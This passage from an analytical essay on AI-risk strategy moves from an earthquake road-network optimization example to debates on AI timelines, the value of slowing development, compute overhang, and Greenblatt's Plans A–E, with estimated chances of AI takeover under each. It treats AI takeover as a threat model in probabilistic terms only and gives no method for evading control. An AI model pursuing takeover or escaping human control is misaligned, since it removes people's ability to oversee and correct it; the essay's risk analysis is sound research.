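The three links also show why judging preventive measures one at a time is risky. Strengthening each link alone would raise the route's chance of survival by 10, 17 and 17 percentage points, or about 43 in total before rounding. Strengthening all three raises it by 61. Unlike the research and the campaign, links on the same route are worth more together than separately. Schichl and Sellmann prove that strengthening other links can either raise or lower the value of strengthening a given link. Strengthening a link may be useless until the town strengthens the next one along, then valuable, then useless again once a shorter route is safe.

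Peeta and colleagues had to ignore these interactions to get an answer, because there are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) patterns of surviving and failed links, and strengthening one link changes the probability of every pattern. They used a million randomly drawn patterns to estimate the benefit of strengthening each link alone, then chose the set with the largest total benefit that the budget allowed. Exact figures in Prestwich, Rossi and Tarim (2017), *Stochastic Constraint Programming as Reinforcement Learning*, show that the resulting expected route lengths, including penalties, were between 1.4% and 12% above the best possible, depending on the budget and the penalty.

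### Merging a billion scenarios

Most of the billion patterns differ only in ways that don't matter, so *Earthquake Scenario Reduction by Symmetry Reasoning* (Prestwich, 2012) merges equivalent ones. For one of the five pairs, the shortest route consists of links 10 and 13. If both survive, the state of the other 28 links doesn't affect that route, so 2²⁸ patterns (about 268 million) can be treated as a single scenario. Its probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and strengthening link 10 raises it to 0.60. Merging patterns this way for each pair reduces the billion scenarios to 343. These scenarios stay the same whichever links the city strengthens, and only their probabilities need recalculating.

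Using this method, Prestwich, Laumanns and Kawas (2013), in *Value interchangeability in scenario generation*, found exact solutions to a problem that others had only been able to approximate. Each combination of budget and penalty took about five minutes. Schichl and Sellmann then solved all six combinations in under half a second in total. They grouped the patterns by shortest surviving route and searched only plans that leave too little money for another link. Haus, Michini and Laumanns (2017), in *Scenario Aggregation using Binary Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty*, found a more compact way to store the merged scenarios, which let them rewrite the task as an ordinary optimization problem with linear constraints. Commercial software solved it in one second, or in 36 seconds without the cap on route length.

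These times depend on the network being small. When Schichl and Sellmann split Istanbul's links into shorter pieces that the city could strengthen separately, the time for an exact solution rose from 0.03 seconds with 30 links to 26 seconds with 90 and nearly four hours with 150. They also proved that if P and NP are different, a widely believed conjecture in computer science, no fast method for networks in general can guarantee a plan within any fixed percentage of the best one.

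### Why standard models fix the probabilities

Stochastic programming is the branch of optimization for decisions of this kind, where someone acts now, a random event occurs, and they then respond as well as they can. Like leverage weighting, its standard model assumes that the first decision has no effect on the probabilities, which Pantuso and Hewitt (2025) call a fundamental assumption in *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*.

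Researchers in this field make the assumption knowingly, because it makes problems much easier to solve. With fixed probabilities, the expected cost of a plan x is

Σ P(s) × cost(x, s)

which is a weighted sum over the scenarios s. If the cost in each scenario is a simple function of the plan, so is the sum. Once P(s) also depends on x, the formula multiplies one function of the plan by another. In the Istanbul problem it is worse still, because the probability of each pattern is itself a product of 30 factors, each of which depends on whether the city strengthens a particular link.

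Assuming that plans don't affect the probabilities also lets software rule out many plans at once. The usual technique, called the L-shaped method, calculates one plan's expected later costs and derives from them a limit on how good every other plan could be. Fatemi-Anaraki, Grunow and colleagues (2026) explain in *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* that when plans do affect the probabilities, a limit derived from one plan holds only for plans that lead to the same probabilities, so the software has to derive new limits for each new set of probabilities.

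Pantuso and Hewitt consider a problem with as many as 5⁷ = 78,125 sets of probabilities. A manufacturer has up to seven factories, each of which can run at up to five levels of production, and the level affects how much of a factory's output is likely to be usable. Their method attaches each limit to the probabilities it came from, so that it applies only to plans that lead to those probabilities. They tested the method on 2,480 invented problems of three types, with half an hour for each. It solved all the problems of two types and 96% of those of the third. A leading commercial solver solved 91%, 32% and 50% of the three types, even though it could use up to 32 processor threads and the new method used one.

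Fatemi-Anaraki and colleagues went further, using limits that hold for every set of probabilities or for large groups of them, so the software doesn't have to check each set separately. They studied which products a firm should make at which plants. Giving a plant more products makes it less efficient, and moving production abroad can reduce demand because of tariffs. In one example, allowing for these effects improved the result by at most 3.2%, so a firm in that position would lose little by treating the probabilities as fixed.

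Another approach is to convert the problem into one where the probabilities are fixed. *Solving Two-Stage Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty via Random Variable Transformation* gives a general method for one class of problems. The conversion is easy for the two bridges. A random number between 0 and 1 is drawn for each bridge to represent how hard the earthquake hits it. An ordinary bridge falls if its number is above 0.7, and a strengthened one falls if its number is above 0.9. Strengthening doesn't affect the draws, so they meet Savage's requirement on states. Strengthening the first bridge prevents the loss when its number is between 0.7 and 0.9 and the second bridge's number is above 0.7. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and 0.06 × $100 million is the $6 million found earlier. For large problems, however, Fatemi-Anaraki and colleagues warn that such conversions usually spoil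 the mathematical properties that make a problem easy to solve.

### Events with no record of failures

The engineers left out the probability shift because of a computing problem that AI strategists don't have when comparing a few actions across two scenarios. Once the probabilities are known, the full formula takes one line, but strategists lack the numbers to put into it.

Istanbul's survival probabilities are also less precise than they look. Peeta and colleagues scored each link by how many of its bridges and viaducts a city plan classed as "less risky" and how many as "very risky", then used the score to assign the link one of five survival probabilities. They set the probability after strengthening to 1 on the advice of engineers working on the project. If strengthening raised each link's probability only to 0.9, the three-link route would survive with a probability of 0.73 instead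 of 1.

The same kind of error could change the choice between the bridge and the ferry. Strengthening has to raise the bridge's probability of survival to at least 0.85 to save as much as the ferry does. An engineer who estimates 0.9 can support that figure with load calculations and the record of similar bridges in past earthquakes. A first treaty between AI powers would have no record of similar treaties to support an estimate. Afterwards, people could see whether AI arrived early, but not whether it would have done so without the treaty.

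A rival government may also respond to a campaign in ways that undo part of its effect, whereas strengthening one bridge doesn't weaken the other or make the earthquake stronger. Road planners can also often treat failures as independent. Peeta and colleagues do so because Istanbul's bridges differ in design, age and soil, though later work, including the 2018 article *Improving post-disaster road network accessibility by strengthening links against failures*, drops the assumption. The assumption can change the estimates a great deal. If both of the town's bridges had the same design and were shaken equally, both would collapse or both would survive. The expected loss would be $30 million instead of $9 million, and strengthening one bridge would save $20 million instead of $6 million. Efforts to prevent an AI disaster may well fail together too, since a race between governments could weaken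 several safeguards at once.

When insurers know a risk well, their premiums offer a check on such estimates. If a town strengthens a bridge, its new premium shows what an insurer with money at stake thinks the work achieved. Nobody sells insurance against a permanent loss of human control over AI, so this check isn't available there.

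## Short or long timelines: where AI safety work matters most

Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, so people who work on AI risk also argue about which arrival dates to prepare for. When several of them debated this in 2026, they mostly discussed where an extra year of one person's work would do the most good, and treated the arrival date as something that person could not affect.

### Why prepare for early arrival

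Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines. Multiplier condenses his reasons into two. The first is that short timelines are neglected, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument about crowding. The second is that people can target their work better when planning for the near future, because they probably know which companies and countries would build powerful AI in 2028, roughly how they would build it, and which political leaders would be in power.

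Greenblatt also thinks AI is riskier if it arrives early, and that most kinds of work do more good where the risk is higher. He expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early. A method for monitoring today's language models might need adapting for the systems of 2040, but a method based on guesses about those systems could be useless next year.

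These are reasons to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, and Greenblatt also thinks that probability is high. Multiplier, which largely follows his view, gives roughly a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Some forecasts are now earlier, including *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which predicts that 2027 will probably bring AI systems that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They revised their forecast in November, after the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

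Their forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows development by much, so it doesn't rule out delay as a response.

Delaney leans toward preparing for early arrival too, partly because mistakes in that direction are easier to correct. Someone who prepares for 2028 has time to make a new plan if AI arrives later, while someone who prepares for 2040 may have none if it arrives sooner. But a few slow projects, such as building a community of researchers, can't be rushed at the end. In favor of preparing for later arrival, he notes that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, that some international agreements may need many steps in sequence, and that anyone who finds the Trump administration unreceptive may do better to plan for a later one. He tentatively settles on the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have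 arrived.

### Why spread the effort more widely

Greenblatt was replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues for what he calls broad timelines. Ord reasons that well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord thinks slow projects are better than they look to people who have one early date in mind. He used to believe there was no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. New research fields and organizations can grow for decades, which may more than make up for the risk that AI arrives first. He also expects that if AI arrives in 2035, the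 world will have different leaders, perhaps different leading companies and a much stronger Chinese chip industry, so plans tailored to 2026 may not fit.

The 80% figure covers only the risk of being too late and leaves out Greenblatt's point that direct work now may be worth more because so few people are doing it. Ord accepts this point and says it sometimes matters more than the risk of being too late. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for timelines.

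Ord and Greenblatt disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ord wants governments and academics to prepare more for AI arriving early. His doubt is only about AI risk specialists, who he suspects already focus on early arrival enough, or too much. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should go into making the future better if humans keep control, and that this work matters more if AI arrives late. He doesn't currently agree, but he is very uncertain.

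Michael Dickens has a different objection to how the field divides its effort. He thinks it puts too much work into alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and too little into lengthening timelines. The less time researchers have, the less likely they are to solve alignment in time. Short timelines can therefore weaken the case for research and strengthen the case for delay, though Dickens acknowledges that the feasibility of each also matters. His essay *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* lists a pause in frontier development among four ways to handle the problems that would remain even after alignment is solved.

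Even if Greenblatt's reasons for focusing on the early arrival of AI are all correct, they don't settle whether to do research to prepare for an early arrival or try to prevent one.

### Decision importance adjusted for leverage

Multiplier applies the method most explicitly in its calculation about the master's degree. The calculation starts from when the most important decisions about AI will be made, because some come before AI reaches a given milestone and others come years after. The first column of figures comes from Greenblatt's rough shares, and the second comes from the essay's own guesses about leverage. The essay calls the result a "decision importance, adjusted for leverage" distribution.

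| Period | Share of important decisions | Relative leverage | Product | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

In the example, the degree takes up 2027 and 2028, then makes the student 40% more effective through 2036. Based on the importance of decisions alone, the student gives up 15 points and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worth it. After the adjustment for leverage, the student gives up 44 points to gain about 17.

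Multiplier warns that the leverage figures may be totally wrong, since they come from reusing answers to a somewhat different survey question. The conclusion about the degree doesn't require them to be very accurate, because the degree stops being worthwhile if leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times leverage in the following eight years.

The same table would mislead somebody who used it to judge a delay. Suppose a campaign moved five points of decision importance from before 2029 to 2029–2032. The products would then add up to 0.93 instead of 1.03, as though the campaign had destroyed a tenth of something valuable. All it would have reduced is the good that one extra worker can do. Leverage before 2029 is high largely because the world would be badly prepared, and a world that needs an extra worker less may well be a better one. (Multiplier doesn't use the table that way.)

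### Forethought's three scenarios

In a Forethought note, Taylor and MacAskill challenge the preference for early-arrival scenarios on its own terms, questioning whether leverage is highest in them. They compare three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely reaches automation first. Better software drives most of the rapid progress that follows, governments have done little to prepare, and no binding international agreement on powerful AI exists. The AI safety community is fairly rich but has no time to spend most of its money well. In the 2035 scenario, today's AI has had nearly a decade to spread through the economy, institutions are more used to it, and China has a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely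 to be ahead. Progress after automation is probably slower than in either earlier scenario, so people might be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labor to manage the transition.

The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the definition of leverage as a formula:

ΔEV = [(Pₓ − P_b)·K_b + Pₓ·(Kₓ − K_b)] | F

P is the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and K is how good the future would be if takeover is avoided, on a scale from 0 (takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript b marks the value under some baseline, such as doing nothing, and x marks the value under the best available action. F is a particular timeline.

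The first term, which Forethought calls takeover impact, is the reduction in takeover risk times the value of the future it protects. The second term, trajectory impact, is the improvement in that future times the chance of avoiding takeover. Suppose that chance is 60% in the 2027 scenario, and take Taylor's estimate of 0.21 for K. Raising the chance to 61% is worth 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021, while raising K to 0.22 is worth 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.0060. However, raising K by 0.01 may be much harder than reducing takeover risk by one percentage point.

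The bar before F means that everything in the brackets assumes one arrival date, so the formula can't account for an action that changes that date.

For work against takeover, they find that the best scenario to focus on depends on the resource. The future without takeover looks best in the 2035 scenario, so someone has to cut the risk by about 29% more in the 2027 scenario to do equal good on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once can probably do this. Donors may not be able to, because it is hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. For work on improving the future without takeover, they tentatively recommend focusing on the 2045 scenario, because people are more likely to avoid takeover in it and benefit from the work.

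### How good the future would be without takeover

The estimates of K come from multiplying four probabilities. Each assumes that takeover and the failures in the rows above it have not happened.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
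| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product of the four rows | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| K as printed in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all of the world's resources. Taylor's first row shows why the middle date does best. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, and thinks extreme concentration would follow about half the time. For the United States, the chance of a decisive advantage falls from 85% to 55% to 35%, and the risk of a coup given that advantage falls from 22% to 10% to 7%. The chance of extreme concentration for 2027 is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 ×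 0.22, or about 24%, mostly from an American coup. For 2045 it is about 27%, nearly all from China.

MacAskill's totals are much lower mainly because he doubts that the people in power will have good enough values, meaning values that careful reflection would lead to the right place. He puts the probability that they will at between 14% and 20%, while Taylor puts it at 55% to 65%. Taylor calls her figures in the last three of these rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of his figure in the last row.

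Five of the six products match the printed totals closely, and the difference between 0.042 and 0.043 for MacAskill doesn't matter in practice. The exception is Taylor's figure for 2045. Her rows give 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40, or about 0.157, but the printed total is 0.14, which is too large a gap to come from rounding the final answer. Either she changed a row after calculating the total or the total is a slip. The factor of 1.93 between 2035 and 2045 is based on the printed total, and it falls to about 1.75 if the product of the rows is used instead. This doesn't change the ranking of the dates for work on takeover, but it does change the value of delaying AI until 2045.

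### What moving the date would be worth

The value of each scenario is P times K. The note says P is probably higher on longer timelines but gives no figures, so the next table uses illustrative values of 60%, 75% and 80%, which are not estimates by Taylor or MacAskill. For Taylor's 2045 scenario, the table uses the product of her rows.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of avoiding takeover | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
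| Scenario's value on Taylor's figures | 0.126 | 0.203 | 0.125 |
| Gain over 2027 | – | +0.077 | −0.001 |
| Scenario's value on MacAskill's figures | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| Gain over 2027 | – | +0.025 | +0.008 |

Moving five percentage points of probability from the 2027 scenario to the 2035 scenario adds about 0.0038 on Taylor's figures and 0.0012 on MacAskill's. If the 2027 scenario has a probability of one half, a research project would have to cut takeover risk within it by 3.6 percentage points on Taylor's figures, or 5.6 on MacAskill's, to achieve the same gain. Those are large effects for a research project, but moving five points of probability is also a large effect for a campaign.

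Only part of the gain from reaching 2035 depends on delay making takeover less likely. If the chance of avoiding takeover stayed at 60%, the 2035 scenario would still be worth 0.162 on Taylor's figures, and nearly half the improvement would remain. That remaining gain depends on K being higher in 2035, which Taylor and MacAskill are unsure of.

Moving probability to 2045 is a modest gain on MacAskill's figures and makes almost no difference on Taylor's. However, Taylor's printed total of 0.14 doesn't match the rows in the appendix. If the total is right, the 2045 scenario is worth only 0.112 and the move loses 0.014. The chance of avoiding takeover in 2045 would then have to be 90% to offset the loss, compared with about 80% if the rows are right.

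A pessimist could ignore the mismatch, because this comparison depends on the ratio between the chances of avoiding takeover in the two scenarios. On Taylor's figures, the move is a gain if the later chance is at least 1.34 times the earlier one, using the product of the rows, or 1.5 times, using the printed total. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% in 2027 and 50% in 2045 has a ratio of 1.67, so the move is a gain for them either way.

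An action that slows AI development in general would also delay AI in scenarios where it would otherwise arrive in 2035. Suppose it moves five percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2035 and another five from 2035 to 2045. The probability of the 2035 scenario stays the same, so the net effect is to move five points from 2027 to 2045. This eliminates the benefit on Taylor's figures and reduces it to about a third on MacAskill's. A slowdown that applies only when AI is arriving very early would keep the full benefit, which is a reason to prefer rules triggered by fast progress over permanent obstacles.

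### Late because it was hard, or late because somebody held it back

All of these values depend on the assumption that an action can turn a 2027 future into one like Forethought's 2035 scenario. That is often false, because a future where AI is held back until 2035 can differ from one where it was always going to arrive then. Similarly, a river may reach the top of its banks late because there was little rain or because a dam held it back, but in the second case there is much more water behind the dam.

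Forethought expects slower progress after automation in the later scenarios, partly because AI may be hard to improve. If each advance takes more work, powerful AI arrives later and then improves more slowly. This slower takeoff makes it easier for institutions to see problems coming and gives people more time to use AI systems they can control. Learning that automation won't happen until 2035 would therefore be good news, because it would suggest that AI is hard to improve, but a treaty that delayed automation until then would not change how hard AI is to improve.

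Someone who credits a slowdown with the full value of the 2035 scenario treats everything good about that scenario as if the slowdown had caused it. Jeffrey's and Lewis's formulas differ over this distinction between what an action indicates and what it causes. The correct gain depends on the value of a future that was heading for 2027 but was delayed to 2035. Forethought's figures don't include that value, because the note compares its scenarios as given and wasn't meant to estimate the value of a slowdown.

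Some of the other advantages of a late date should remain. Researchers would still have eight more years to work on safety, unless the delay also stopped them from studying capable systems. Governments and companies could get used to the AI that already exists. China would also have eight more years to build up its chip industry, which Taylor and MacAskill count as a disadvantage, and it could gain even more if only the United States slowed down.

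A future in which AI is deliberately held back might also be better in some ways than one in which it arrives late naturally. Forethought suspects that current AI systems are unusually easy to make safe because they learn from human writing, and a long natural delay makes it more likely that some other kind of system will replace them. If AI could have arrived in 2027 with current methods, a pause might well keep those methods in use. Governments that had enforced a pause would also already have inspectors and a working agreement, which they might lack if AI were late only because it needed a breakthrough.

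Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that holding AI back until 2035 allows more preparation but doesn't slow takeoff, so the chance of avoiding takeover rises only to 66% and K to 0.23. The future is then worth 0.152, and the gain is 0.026, about a third of the 0.077 in the table. If a well-run international agreement raised the chance to 80% and K to 0.28, the gain would be 0.098. If one country stopped alone and a less careful rival took the lead, leaving the chance at 58% and K at 0.18, the delay would cause a loss of 0.022. A deliberate delay can therefore lead to a future worth more or less than the naturally late scenario.

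### Chips that pile up during a pause

The main thing that builds up during a pause in AI training is computing power. If companies keep making better chips while a rule stops them from training stronger models, they can move much faster once the rule ends. People in the field call this a compute overhang. An older essay, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, cites this overhang as a reason not to impose a moratorium on large training runs. It argues that starting soon, while there is little spare computing power, makes takeoff slower, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.

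*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race in which the follower's catch-up time is 12 months when a pause begins and falls to about 5.7 months after both sides have kept to the pause for 24 months. The result is nearly the same whether a full-speed takeoff would have lasted 18 months or 36. A world that has waited two years under an agreement therefore has less time to react if the agreement breaks down. Nothing similar happens in a world where AI arrives late because it is hard to build, since companies there have been using all their chips throughout.

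Faster progress after a pause isn't always worse, however. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of each month spent with a risky system from the danger of each step up in capability. It writes the change in total hazard from a pause as the difference between two amounts, which can be abbreviated as

ΔH = δ·h(F*) − S

Here δ is the length of the pause, h(F*) is the monthly hazard of the system the lab holds at capability level F*, and S is the exposure saved afterwards. The pause saves exposure because the lab then has more computing power and spends less time at each of the later, possibly more dangerous levels. In the paper's worked case, the two amounts are equal when the pause starts in month 12.8. Starting earlier lowers the total risk, and starting later raises it.

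The result assumes that the danger per month during each step up is proportional to speed, so going twice as fast doubles the danger per month but halves the number of months. If the danger rises faster than that, as people who worry about an overhang believe, catching up quickly could add risk. The formula also leaves out what safety researchers learn during the pause, which is why most advocates of a pause want one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the interests of people alive today and favors moving quickly to human-level AI and pausing briefly there, for many settings of its models. The paper and the worked case favor different moments for a pause partly because they count different things.

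A date alone isn't enough to estimate the value of a delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, to delay superintelligence until 2040. To estimate the proposal's value, one would need to know what companies could do in the meantime, who would be ahead in 2040, and how many unused chips there would be. Averaging the values of two of Forethought's scenarios wouldn't give the answer, even though 2040 falls halfway between their dates.

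The last of these depends on how people impose the delay. A cap on training runs lets chips accumulate. A limit on chip production would slow development before the deadline and leave fewer chips to switch on afterwards, so it might produce a future closer to the naturally late one. It would also leave fewer chips for other users, including safety researchers.

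## Greenblatt's five plans: working within low political will or raising it

Capping training runs or limiting chip production requires governments or companies to accept delay or expense for the sake of safety. People in the field call this willingness political will. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts possible futures by their level of political will instead of by date, and asks what the best plan would be at each of five levels, one more than the title lists.

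| Plan | Political will | Time secured for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company uses its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with minimal support from above | No set period |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower total risk by 0.68 percentage points. He put the risk under Plan D at about 45%, according to *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA. The essay describes Plan D as roughly today's world, in which maybe ten people inside each company are trying to get safety measures adopted. Moving one percentage point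 of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower total risk by 0.38 percentage points.

Greenblatt concluded from the plans' probabilities and risks that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. Each plan contributes its probability times its risk to the total, so there is most to gain where both are high. By 2026 he gave Plan D a 28% chance of happening and still put its risk at about 45%, so that plan alone adds about 12.6 percentage points to the total risk. But the calculation takes the 28% as given, and CeSIA's head objects that the framework "treats political will as a fixed variable rather than a strategic lever".

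That describes the framework fairly, but not Greenblatt himself. His advice for Plan E is to raise political will. Plan C happens only if a company's leaders choose to use their lead for safety, so persuading them to do so shifts probability from Plan D to Plan C. In 2026 he also helped write the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown, which is also called Plan A. When it came out, he said that it wasn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile, and that partial or badly executed versions would still help. His comment appears in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blog post that collects responses to the proposal. He evidently values both raising political will and working within low political will, and comparing the two is a matter of arithmetic.

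### A tenth off the risk, or a point of probability moved

The fullest set of figures comes from Eli Lifland's supplement to the proposal, which Hamamoto summarizes in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). Its definitions differ somewhat from Greenblatt's. In the new Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI program to widen its own lead. Plan C is split into C+, a slowdown backed by domestic regulation, and C, a slowdown that the leading company undertakes alone. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed with at least 1% of resources spent on safety, and anything less counts as Plan E.

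The next table uses Lifland's risk estimates and the ranges that five of the proposal's authors gave for the chance of each plan happening. The last three columns show by how many percentage points total takeover risk would fall.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Takeover risk | Cut that risk by a tenth | Move one point to the next safer plan | Move one point to Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
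| D | 25–50% | 75% | 1.9–3.8 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| C | 10–20% | 60% | 0.6–1.2 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| C+ | 8–25% | 55% | 0.4–1.4 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| B | 8–15% | 50% | 0.4–0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A | 3–15% | 28% | 0.1–0.4 | – | – |

Leverage weighting would put zeros in the last two columns. Even with the correct figures, in every row, cutting a plan's risk by a tenth does more good than moving one percentage point of probability. But one point is only a fiftieth to a twenty-fifth of Plan D's probability, so it is again fairer to ask what share of a plan's probability would have to move to do as much good as the cut.

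Let p be the plan's probability, r its risk and r′ the risk of the plan that replaces it. The cut gains 0.1·p·r. Moving a share s of the plan's probability gains s·p·(r − r′). The two are equal when

s = 0.1·r / (r − r′)

The result no longer depends on the plan's probability. That helps because the authors' estimates of it differ by a factor of two for Plan D, and the estimates also change over time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, soon changed his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, according to Lawfare.

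| Starting plan | Share that must move to the next safer plan | Share that must move to Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 16% |
| C | 120% | 19% |
| C+ | 110% | 20% |
| B | 23% | 23% |

Moving all of Plan C's probability to Plan C+ would do less good than cutting Plan C's risk by a tenth, and moving all of Plan C+'s probability to Plan B would do less good than cutting Plan C+'s risk by a tenth. Half of Plan D's probability would have to move to Plan C to do as much good as cutting Plan D's risk by a tenth. Moving probability to Plan A does more good than making the starting plan safer if a campaign can move between a sixth and a quarter of that plan's probability with the resources needed to cut its risk by a tenth. The share needed is smallest where the starting plan is most dangerous.

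Lifland's figures don't include Plan E, but Greenblatt's 2025 figures do. On those figures, moving a quarter of Plan E's probability to Plan D, or 11% of it to Plan A, would reduce overall risk as much as cutting the risk within Plan E by a tenth. Hardly anyone in Plan E is working to make AI safe, so cutting the risk from within would presumably be very difficult. This fits Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on raising political will in that scenario.

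### Whether small steps are worth taking

CeSIA's head argues that nobody has to leap from Plan D to Plan A, because each increase in political will brings a worthwhile improvement. Lifland estimates that each step lowers the risk of takeover, but by very different amounts: 15 percentage points from D to C, 5 from C to C+, 5 from C+ to B and 22 from B to A. Lifland also estimates the chance of a great future, which depends on more than avoiding takeover. That chance is 10% under D, 20% under C, 25% under both C+ and B, and 42% under A, so the step from C+ to B doesn't improve it. The authors worry that Plan B could lead to war or give too few people too much power.

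Small steps are worth more if they lead to larger ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that it might be best to begin with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement. If one in four of the futures that reach C+ went on to Plan A, moving a point from C to C+ would be worth 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.27, or about 0.12, more than twice the 0.05 in the table. The share needed to match cutting Plan C's risk by a tenth would fall from an impossible 120% to about 51%.

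The same reasoning can apply to Plan A. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that it would work as written, because he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. For him, most of the value of reaching Plan A depends on whether governments then switch to Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development, which he believes has a chance of working. He thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to make that switch.

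### How much the authors' disagreements matter

The authors disagree widely about how dangerous a race would be. Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover under Plan D at 45%, and Kokotajlo puts it at 90%. This makes little difference to the comparison, because a more dangerous race raises the value of both escaping the race and cutting its risk by a tenth. On Greenblatt's 2026 figures, about 17% of Plan D's probability would have to move to Plan A to match the benefit of cutting Plan D's risk by a tenth. With Kokotajlo's figure for Plan D and any figure for Plan A in the authors' range of 19% to 30%, the share is between 13% and 15%.

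The risk that remains under Plan A matters more. Greenblatt's estimate of that risk rose from 7% in 2025 to about 19% in 2026, and the share needed rose with it, from 12% to 17%. CeSIA's head suggests the lower figure requires a near-ideal Plan A. If so, much of the benefit depends on how well governments carry out the plan, and a campaign that wins a weak agreement should get credit for only part of that benefit.

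The largest disagreement is over Plan C, where Larsen, the proposal's lead author, and Kokotajlo put the takeover risk at roughly 70% and Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. If Greenblatt is right, a company that uses its lead to work on safety removes nearly as much risk as an international agreement would (25 percentage points compared with 26). That is a strong reason to concentrate on the companies, since persuading one board is surely easier than persuading two rival governments.

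Greenblatt's two figures may not be comparable. The 20% comes from the main text of the proposal, where Lifland's figure for Plan C is about 50%, ten points lower than in his supplement. If the 20% is too low by the same amount, Plan C removes 15 points of risk instead of 25, and an international agreement is clearly better. So the case for stopping at Plan C depends on how much a lead of a few months can improve safety, and the people who worked on these plans together disagree about that by 50 points.

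All these calculations also use average risks, so they may overstate the gain if a campaign mostly changes borderline futures, such as those where the leading company was already nearly willing to slow down. Lifland's estimates assume that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029, which brings them closer to the effect of choosing the plan. The comparison of arrival dates was less reliable in this respect, because a late date might only be a sign that AI was hard to build.

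### What research adds under several plans at once

The tables understate the value of research in one respect. A technique that makes AI safer during a race would probably also help under Plans C, C+ and B. Using the midpoints of the ranges, cutting Plan D's risk by a tenth lowers overall risk by 2.8 points, while cutting the risk of all four plans by a tenth lowers it by 5.2. A campaign would then have to move about 30% of Plan D's probability to Plan A, instead of 16%, to match the larger reduction.

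One reason to leave Plan A out of that sum is the amount of safety work others would do under it. According to Hamamoto, the supplement's estimate is about 200 researcher-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A. With a million researcher-years, other people would discover almost anything that one person could discover today. This is an extreme case of Cotton-Barratt's point about crowding, and it supports Greenblatt's view that technical work should be aimed at futures with little political will. The difference also shows how much safety work a move from Plan D to Plan A could add, since no research organization could hire enough people to make up the gap.

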